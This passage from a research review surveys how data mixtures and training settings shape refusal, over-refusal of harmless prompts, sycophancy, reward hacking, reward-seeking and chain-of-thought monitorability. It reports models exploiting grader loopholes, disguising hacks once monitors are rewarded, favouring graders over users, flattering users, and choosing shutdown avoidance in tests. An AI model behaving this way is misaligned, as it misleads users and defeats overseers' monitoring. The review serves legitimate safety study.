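Of the other four branches, the two trained on differently filtered web text and on mathematics gave no protection. Writing about how AI should behave gave almost none, although it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so the safety text probably did not work just by getting the model to memorize refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text contains no special safety material, yet after preference training its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal. Three seeds give a weak test, but the result leaves open which properties of a text protect refusal.

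To test whether the order of training data matters, Lu and colleagues trained two more models on the same filtered web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first, so the effect of the safety text depended on when it appeared in training.

The same pattern appeared when reinforcement learning on arithmetic replaced preference training. When rewarded only for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web and safety branches reached 59.4 and 58.7 per cent accuracy, and their refusal rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points. On a second task, combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 40.0 and 39.8 per cent, and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. The branches earned nearly the same reward on each task, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed that refusal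 fell eight to eleven points further in the web branch.

Preference training changed the weights of the two branches by almost exactly the same relative amount, so a smaller weight change does not explain why one branch lost little refusal. Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism. They compared the branches along an internal direction associated with refusal, but it did not clearly separate them.

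The effect fades when the final block is small compared with the training before it. When the final block was 500 million tokens, safety text had an advantage over web text of 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point advantage had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it could be zero. After 49 billion tokens of earlier training, a smaller block of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, but one of 5 million had almost none. Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7 per cent as long as its pretraining, so a late stage in a real pipeline can be large enough to produce the effect, but safety text would normally fill only part of it.

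Milder preference training also leaves less loss to prevent. When it used a smaller set of human votes and ran for about 160 steps instead of 469, the web branch lost 9.1 points and the safety branch lost 6.8, and their final scores were within about a point of each other.

After preference training, the safety branch scored slightly lower on capability than the web branch, averaging 40.2 per cent across four benchmarks against 41.1, with standard deviations of 0.2 points or less. The gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning. One of the four benchmarks, the general-knowledge test MMLU, could hardly show a loss because both models scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

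The safety branch also refused more of the harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, and the two models' answers differed at most weakly in their scores from a harm classifier. So the final block preserved a general tendency to refuse, and there is little sign that it made the model better at recognizing harm.

### Safety text at other points in pretraining

A larger experiment supports the idea that a small amount of text can have a lasting effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion more. About 1 per cent of one model's training tokens came from synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The researchers tested each model by giving it a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown.

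The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with the added documents. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the rate only to 31 per cent. The synthetic documents described scenarios like those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on questions for which no such documents existed. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34 per cent for the ordinary model and 9 per cent for the model with the added documents.

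Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by up to four points in these experiments, so safety and capability may have changed together. The reported error bars reflect variation across different wordings of the questions, not across repeated training runs.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), by contrast, reports the highest safety under ordinary use when safety data was added in the middle of pretraining. Starting early made models easier to steer towards safe answers, while starting later could make them more robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data. Lu and colleagues measured only how much refusal survived the next stage, so their order experiment does not show that putting safety data at the end is best for every purpose.

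Safety text also stops being last once a developer adds another training stage. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data in a later stage could override what a model had learned in midtraining. Its main experiments use one simple setting and few seeds, but a developer who relies on late safety text still has to recheck the model after every later stage.

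### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The mixture also matters in safety fine-tuning, where developers teach refusal directly. If every example is a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tested this on five models. Refusal of harmful prompts reached its maximum within a few steps, but three of the models were refusing more than 80 per cent of harmless prompts by step 10, and the other two by step 30. Mixing in helpful answers partly restored the models' ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With the best mixtures, the models refused about 90 to 93 per cent of harmful prompts and 14.0 to 22.6 per cent of harmless ones. The best ratio was different for each model.

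Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, ran into the same problem by accident while adding safety training to a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. They expanded the set of refusal examples without adding general data, so general data fell from about 49 to 10.6 per cent of the mix. The new model refused half of the harmless requests in a small test.

They then varied the share deliberately. Six training runs used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, with enough general data to make up between 10 and 60 per cent of the mix. Converted from percentages to counts, the results at four of the six points were:

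| General data | Total examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2,020 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | about 3,030 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | about 3,640 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | about 4,550 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The fall from 11 unnecessary refusals to two is probably real, and it fits the earlier accident. The rise at 60 per cent amounts to two prompts and could easily be chance, as could all the differences in the third column. Menezes and colleagues ran each mixture once and are cautious about both the fall and the rise. They do not discuss training length, which also varied. The number of refusals in the training set was fixed, so adding general data made the set more than twice as large. With the same number of epochs, the runs with more general data trained for more steps, so the scan can't fully separate the effect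 of the share of general data from that of longer training.

The scan also does not show whether capability stayed flat, because Menezes and colleagues measured it only for their final model, in which 48.3 per cent of the mix was general data. The conversational score was slightly higher than before safety training, rising from 2.54 to 2.67 out of 10, but the score for following instructions exactly fell from 27.8 to 22.2 per cent. The percentages fit a test of 36 prompts, in which case the fall would amount to two prompts. On larger safety tests, the final model refused 97.2 per cent of 218 harmful requests and 9.2 per cent of 184 harmless ones.

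Other studies found a similar trade-off with different data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) first trained models only on difficult harmful prompts, then added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, adding the harmless prompts raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 2.1 to 5.1 per cent in one version and from 3.1 to 7.9 per cent in another. But refusal of jailbreak-like harmless prompts fell from 74–84 per cent to 30–51 per cent, and refusal of plain harmless prompts roughly halved. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also varied the amounts of harmful and harmless data, and settled on 1,200 examples of each. A developer who tracks only the attack success rate when choosing these amounts will include too few harmless examples.

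### One safety example in a hundred

Which safety examples a developer adds can matter more than how many. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every hundred task examples, from one of two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks were:

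| Added safety data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% |

A random 1 per cent from BeaverTails, a collection meant to improve safety, nearly tripled the attack success rate, which the paper attributes to noisy examples. The DataRx method considers only harmful requests paired with refusals. For each pair, it compares the model's internal response to the refusal with its internal response to the answer it would have given. It keeps the pairs with the largest gap, because a request the model would already have refused teaches it little. The balanced selection also used only refusals, and its results in the table suggest that this restriction accounts for about two thirds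 of DataRx's improvement over random BeaverTails examples.

Task accuracy generally changed by no more than about two points. When Llama-3 was trained on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, adding random BeaverTails examples raised the attack success rate from 16.5 to 79.2 per cent but lowered accuracy only from 84.6 to 83.6 per cent. This is a much clearer case of safety changing alone than Kim and colleagues' results from tuning learning rates and batch sizes. DataRx reports no repeated seeds, but the attack success rate rose in six of seven tasks for Llama-3 and in all seven for Qwen2.5, usually by far more than seeds alone have changed it. The exception was Llama-3 on translation, where the random examples had almost no effect.

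All these runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. In a preliminary comparison, this rate usually gave higher task accuracy than 2 × 10⁻⁵ but damaged safety more. A developer who tuned for accuracy would therefore tend to pick a learning rate at which the choice of safety examples matters.

When the DataRx team varied the proportion of safety data mixed with school mathematics data, models that became safer generally also refused more harmless requests. Adding more random BeaverTails examples made models less safe, and adding more Aegis data sometimes did too, beyond a small amount. In these tests, the team measured attack success and unnecessary refusals but not accuracy in mathematics.

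### When models start to give way

Changes in data can also affect sycophancy, and in open models researchers can trace sycophancy across training stages. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. Each test describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy, and asks whether it was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict so that every checkpoint starts from the same one. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai define *capitulation* as the probability that the model abandons the first verdict after the user disagrees, minus the probability that it does so after a neutral remark.

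In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after the first 2,000 steps of midtraining. At the batch size Ettinger and colleagues report, those steps cover about 4.2 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the model had already been trained on. If the midtraining data was evenly mixed, only about 260 million of those tokens came from the two instruction collections.

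Instruction data is a plausible cause, because it teaches a model to do what a user asks. But mathematics and reasoning data increased at the same time, and Huang and Cai do not claim to have isolated which data was responsible. Apertus 8B is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Its pretraining mix included instruction-style text, yet its capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Huang and Cai checked that checkpoints understood the task but did not report capability scores alongside capitulation. Midtraining is meant to improve capability, so the jump in OLMo-3 is not evidence that sycophancy changed while capability stayed the same.

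Two models can also give in equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai found that pretraining did little to predict which questions would make the released model give in, but that model's own checkpoint after preference training predicted most of them. Chang and colleagues found nearly the reverse for jailbreaks, where the pretraining run determined which prompts worked. However, Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety-training examples, whereas Huang and Cai compared models whose developers had used different post-training data and methods.

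Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". All four of their base models already did this, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The other is dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but post-trained models often dropped theirs, especially answers they had low confidence in.

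Their measurements also show why the rate of changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model prefers its own answer to the user's by a margin of 1 in log-odds, and the user's claim shifts that margin by 2 toward the user's answer, so the model changes its answer. If post-training widens the margin to 5, the same shift no longer changes the answer, although the claim has as much influence as before. In their measurements, post-training widened the margins by a factor of 2 to 20. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets, but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA.

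### The dispute over preference data

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models showed most of their sycophancy before preference training, which many researchers blame for sycophancy because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. On three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

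Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion. They asked factual multiple-choice questions, objected to the model's correct answers in 11 different ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. For OLMo-3 7B, that rate rose from 12 per cent before preference training to 32 per cent after it. The two studies overlap on two models:

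| Model | Test | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Objections to factual answers (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Rebuttals in mathematics and medicine (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Agreement with stated opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Tülu-3 8B | Rebuttals in mathematics and medicine (Yang and colleagues) | 50.9% | 45.1% |
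| Tülu-3 8B | Agreement with stated opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 84.8% | 92.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The rebuttals in mathematics and medicine escalate through four levels and eventually cite sources, so OLMo-3 already gave way most of the time before preference training. That left less room for an increase than Blank and colleagues' shorter objections did. On Tülu-3 the studies largely agree, with Blank and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both finding slightly less capitulation after preference training.

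The difference between the two models seems to depend on which models wrote the training answers. In about half of OLMo-3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Almost none of the training examples contain an objection, but preference training rewards whatever distinguishes the larger Qwen model from the smaller one, and that apparently includes a tendency to give way.

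Blank and colleagues tested this explanation. Training on that half of the data alone produced a capitulation rate of 35 per cent. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced it to 0.6 per cent. Tülu-3's capitulation rate also more than doubled when they rebuilt its preference data with the same two writers. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variance.

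This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of successive checkpoints, because the prompts and the starting model stayed the same. When Blank and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with preference training. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore matters, and counting examples can underestimate the effect of preference data. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that supervised fine-tuning should contribute more to sycophancy in OLMo-3, which rests on their estimates that the model saw 17 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training and that both kinds were about equally sycophantic on average.

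Yang and colleagues are still right that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, since much of it appears earlier and some preference data reduces it. But they don't report a capability score alongside the sycophancy score at each stage, so their results cannot show whether sycophancy changed while capability stayed the same. Blank and colleagues used only questions that every model first answered correctly, which stops differences in knowledge from distorting the capitulation rate. This filter does not hold overall capability constant, and swapping the labels also trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers, which a developer would probably notice in the headline metric. Replacing one strong answer-writing model with another that capitulates less often might be harder to notice.

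## Settings in preference training and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a grader's scores for its own answers, so it can learn behaviour that scores well even if nobody wrote or approved it. The resulting behaviour depends heavily on what the developer rewards, how far the model may drift from its starting point, and when training stops.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

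Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, give the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. The *KL divergence* is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and grows as the trained model favours answers the reference model would rarely give. A reward model's scores become less reliable as the answers move away from the kind it learned from.

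The setting $\beta$ fixes the exchange rate between reward and drift. If training could maximize the objective exactly, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a flattering answer scores one point more than an honest one, and the reference model produces it a thousandth as often. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies its relative frequency by $e^2$, or about 7, so the flattering answer stays rare. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the flattering answer becomes about 22 times as common as the honest one. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so values of $\beta$ from different projects are comparable only if their reward scales match.

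DPO comes from the same objective, and its $\beta$ has the same role. Olmo 3's version divides by answer length, so for 200-token answers its $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.025. This is a looser constraint than AMALIA's 0.1.

### Step size, steps, weights and rollouts

Real training stops well before the exact optimum, and the other settings determine how far it gets. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method, the model writes $K$ answers to each prompt, called *rollouts*. In the variant that Ono and colleagues use, each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group average:

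$$A_j = r_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The learning rate scales every such change, including the mistaken ones. If the reward model scores a bad answer highly enough to give it a positive advantage, the update makes that answer more likely. Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often starts this way. Each training step repeats this process, so stopping early limits drift, much as a larger $\beta$ does.

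Developers often combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m$$

The weights $w_i$ determine which answer training favours when the signals disagree. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1 - w$, the honest answer has the higher total only while $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer.

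The effect of the number of rollouts is less obvious. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, point out that a group in which every attempt gets the same reward has no positive or negative advantages, so the model learns nothing from it. A rare action gets reinforced only when at least one attempt in a group tries it and succeeds. For an action that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, when nothing else earns a reward, a budget of 512 attempts gives:

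| Attempts per group | Groups | Chance that a group contains a success | Expected groups with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 3.9% | 5.0 |
| 16 | 32 | 14.9% | 4.8 |
| 64 | 8 | 47.4% | 3.8 |
| 256 | 2 | 92.4% | 1.8 |

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained very small models on puzzle games where the right move was sometimes rare, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty. The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn the rare move. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had a 50% chance of learning it, compared with 10% for a run with 10 and 90% for a run with 80. The learning rate and model size changed how many groups a run needed.

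Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some of them. The experiment did not measure safety, but exploiting a flaw in a grader is also a rare action that earns reward. If models likewise tend to learn it fully or not at all, two runs with identical settings could produce one model that almost never exploits the flaw and another that nearly always does.

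### Habits that spread without being rewarded

A behaviour can spread even when no part of the reward refers to it, provided that it tends to occur in high-scoring answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection. In the simplest case, a training step of size $\eta$ raises each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows a trait and $T$ is the model's average, then

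$$\Delta T \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

If a share $p$ of answers has the trait and those answers earn $d$ more reward on average, the covariance is $p(1-p)d$. The trait spreads about 25 times more slowly at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$, so it can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. At $p = 0$ it can't spread. In the paper's simulated GRPO training, a trait was made to correlate with answer quality but was not included in the reward, and the equation closely matched the trait's rise.

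### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

*Reward hacking* means that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality stagnates or falls. The grader may be a reward model that misjudges some outputs or a program whose tests a model can cheat. If training runs are compared by the reward itself, hacking looks like improvement, and choosing the highest-scoring run will tend to select a hacked one. Detecting reward hacking requires a second measure of quality that the training process does not optimize.

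The learning rate can decide whether it happens. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models to summarize online posts, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge how often the summaries beat human-written references. They compared the KL penalty with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a model for keeping its answers varied. The two are closely related, because the KL penalty can be written as

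$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy. The entropy bonus keeps the first term on the right and drops the second, which ties the model to the reference. (Çağatan and Akgün also divided the bonus by answer length, so that models could not collect it by writing more.) The results with the entropy bonus were:

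| Model size | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Hacked the reward | Stable, better than before training |
| 2.8 billion | Hacked the reward | Hacked the reward, no better than before |
| 6.9 billion | Hacked the reward | Stable |

Halving the learning rate again, to 5 × 10⁻⁸, did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing. With the KL penalty, both larger models trained stably at 1 × 10⁻⁶, while every model with the entropy bonus failed at that rate. Whether a learning rate is safe therefore depends on what else limits the model's drift.

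The entropy bonus seems to have had little effect. At the lower rate, the smallest model performed about as well without it, and entropy rose in the runs that failed. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration with only one seed, so the odd result for the middle-sized model may be chance. The failure at the higher rate is more convincing because it occurred at all three model sizes and every bonus strength they tried. But they measured summary quality rather than harm, and a developer who checked summary quality would have noticed the failure.

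### How soon hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, varied more settings and repeated their runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems, using training environments with one of two known loopholes. The 325 runs covered 33 combinations of model size, learning rate, number of rollouts (16 to 64 per problem) and order of problems. For each run they recorded the *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks:

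$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \ge 0.5\}$$

where $H_t$ is the share of hacked attempts at step $t$.

For the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts per problem or the order of the problems could substantially shift the onset of hacking. The onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem, and also when problems were arranged from easy to hard, which is a natural order to choose. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. This may be because, under the covariance formula, the speed at which hacking spreads depends on how much it outscores honest attempts, which in turn depends on how many of the problems the model can already solve.

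Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made a rare action *less* likely to spread, which appears to contradict the result for rollouts, but they held the total number of attempts fixed. If a developer keeps the same number of problems per step and takes more rollouts of each, the total grows, and so does the chance that some attempt finds the loophole.

Repeated runs with the same settings also reached the onset at different times. To measure this variation, Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and split the runs into two halves. The median onset differed between the halves by 23.5 per cent on average, and the two resulting rankings of the recipes had a correlation of only 0.67. Anyone who compares two recipes by running each once will often pick the riskier one.

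Their simulator made better predictions than five real runs did. It represents each problem by the model's probabilities of solving it, hacking it or doing neither. At each simulated step, it samples attempts from those probabilities, then updates the probabilities using patterns learned from earlier runs, including how results on one problem affect others. After learning from ten runs of the small model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an error of 11.3 per cent and ranked the recipes with a correlation of 0.85.

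Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to search for a safer order of the same problems. In real training runs, the chosen order delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 per cent, and the models also became better at solving problems honestly. The ordinary training reward is a poor measure of this improvement because it also increases when a model hacks. The figures cover only hacks that a detector could recognize, in small models with loopholes known in advance.

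Chance can have larger effects when the reward is less specific. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model score its own answers during GRPO, with no criteria. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two wordings of the request for a score. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings. Other styles of answer included loyalty to a political party and praise for the answer's own quality. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and no developer would train an assistant this way, but it shows how much runs with different seeds can diverge when a model's own early samples determine what it learns next.

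### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

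OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

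Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality generally produced good results, as did an *A/B test*, in which the company gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

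Another reason the A/B test was a weak safeguard is that it relied partly on the same kind of rating used to train the update. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery should do well in the test because of that flaw.

Public data suggests that user votes can carry a bias toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined comparisons where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the winning answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset designed to collect diverse values from annotators in five countries, the winning answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3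 points. Across all kinds of claim, the preference for agreement was much weaker, and it was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate.

Developers choose reward weights, so the episode was partly a change of settings. But adding a new signal changes what the model is trained to do, which goes further than adjusting a learning rate, and OpenAI changed the data and memory in the same update. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and never published an experiment that separated these causes or a measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. Sycophancy also appears in models before any preference training, so the new signal probably amplified an existing tendency.

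The model's behaviour seems to have changed while its offline test scores stayed acceptable. In the A/B test, approval and sycophancy probably rose together. Testing each change separately did not reveal the problem either, as expected if several small reductions in the main signal's influence add up to a large one.

### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on rewards. Many developers now use a judge model to score answers during training, and give it a *rubric*, a written list of what to reward. The team started from 3,602 values that AI models express in real conversations, such as supportiveness and empathy, and chose 20 because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

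Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasizing it and one prioritizing its opposite. The instructions for writing them never mentioned sycophancy, but some rubrics rewarded it quite directly. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of the 40 rubrics. They then gave each model about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement and counted how often it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The separate grader used for this test matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time.

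| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Value emphasized | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

The average gap between the paired rubrics was 2.95 points. About two thirds of that came from the emphasized versions rising above the neutral one. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, so the result depended on the number of training steps as well as on the rubric.

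The gap was positive for all 20 values, which would happen about once in a million times if each sign were a coin toss. A three-point gap in a single pair would be weak evidence, because with 3,300 messages, sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of up to about 1.2 points, and variation between training seeds could add more.

In the control, which used 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The effect therefore depends on what a particular rubric rewards, and emphasizing a value does not raise sycophancy in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the main result as a demonstration that the mechanism works, not as an estimate of how often developers cause sycophancy by accident.

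The main comparison measures sycophancy but not capability, so it can't establish that behaviour changed without a change in capability. Still, developers might rewrite a rubric without much thought. The model would still produce fluent, friendly answers, and developers would not see the difference in the training reward, because each model is scored by its own rubric.

### Varied tasks and attention to the grader

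A model might also learn a more general strategy, called *reward-seeking*, of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. Unlike a model that hacks a particular test, a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If training is divided equally among ten environments, a trick that works in only one is reinforced by a tenth of the attempts, whereas attention to the grader can be rewarded in all ten environments.

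An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start, provided the tasks were diverse enough. The boundary between runs where it dominated and runs where it didn't was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the diversity required was roughly a power of the initial rarity.

Developers vary training tasks to make models more generally capable. If this variety also makes models more reward-seeking, developers face a difficult choice, because the training that raises a model's headline score would also make it less trustworthy. This prediction comes from theory, and measuring how reward-seeking changes with task variety in a large production model would provide much stronger evidence.

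Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders and users normally favour the same behaviour. If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of Python loop and then starts using it, the model may be seeking the reward, or it may be assuming that users like that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates these explanations. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents stating that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred another, then observed which preference the models followed.

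This test compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader. This suggests that the number of training steps affects reward-seeking. Reward-seeking and task scores probably rose together, since further training normally improves scores. Because there was only one run, the result does not show how much the trend varies with the seed.

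*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to public versions of another model, Olmo 3, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the finding. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind of tasks, for the trait to emerge. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with checkable rewards makes a model seek reward.

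### Whether written reasoning stays informative

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* can reveal that a model is planning to cheat, and developers use it to monitor training. Training choices also affect how informative it remains.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) studies two indirect measures of monitorability. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing down its reasoning, because a model that can do this has less need to reveal its plans. The second is how well it can control the content of its written reasoning when asked. An increase in either suggests that monitoring will become harder, although Wang et al. call both imperfect proxies.

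Models with lower *perplexity* after pretraining were better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so it falls whenever the loss does. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. As a model's score on this main pretraining metric improves, a monitor is likely to learn less from its written reasoning.

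The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, and that this control fell with additional post-training. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on text written by other models. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on the tasks and rewards, and a developer can't infer it from the number of training steps.

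Deng and colleagues warn that adding a monitor's verdict to the reward, so that detected reward hacks score badly, can teach models to disguise their hacking. The measured rate of hacking would then fall while the behaviour continued, so they preferred to look for training recipes that delay hacking.

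## Sampling temperature and other settings at the time of use

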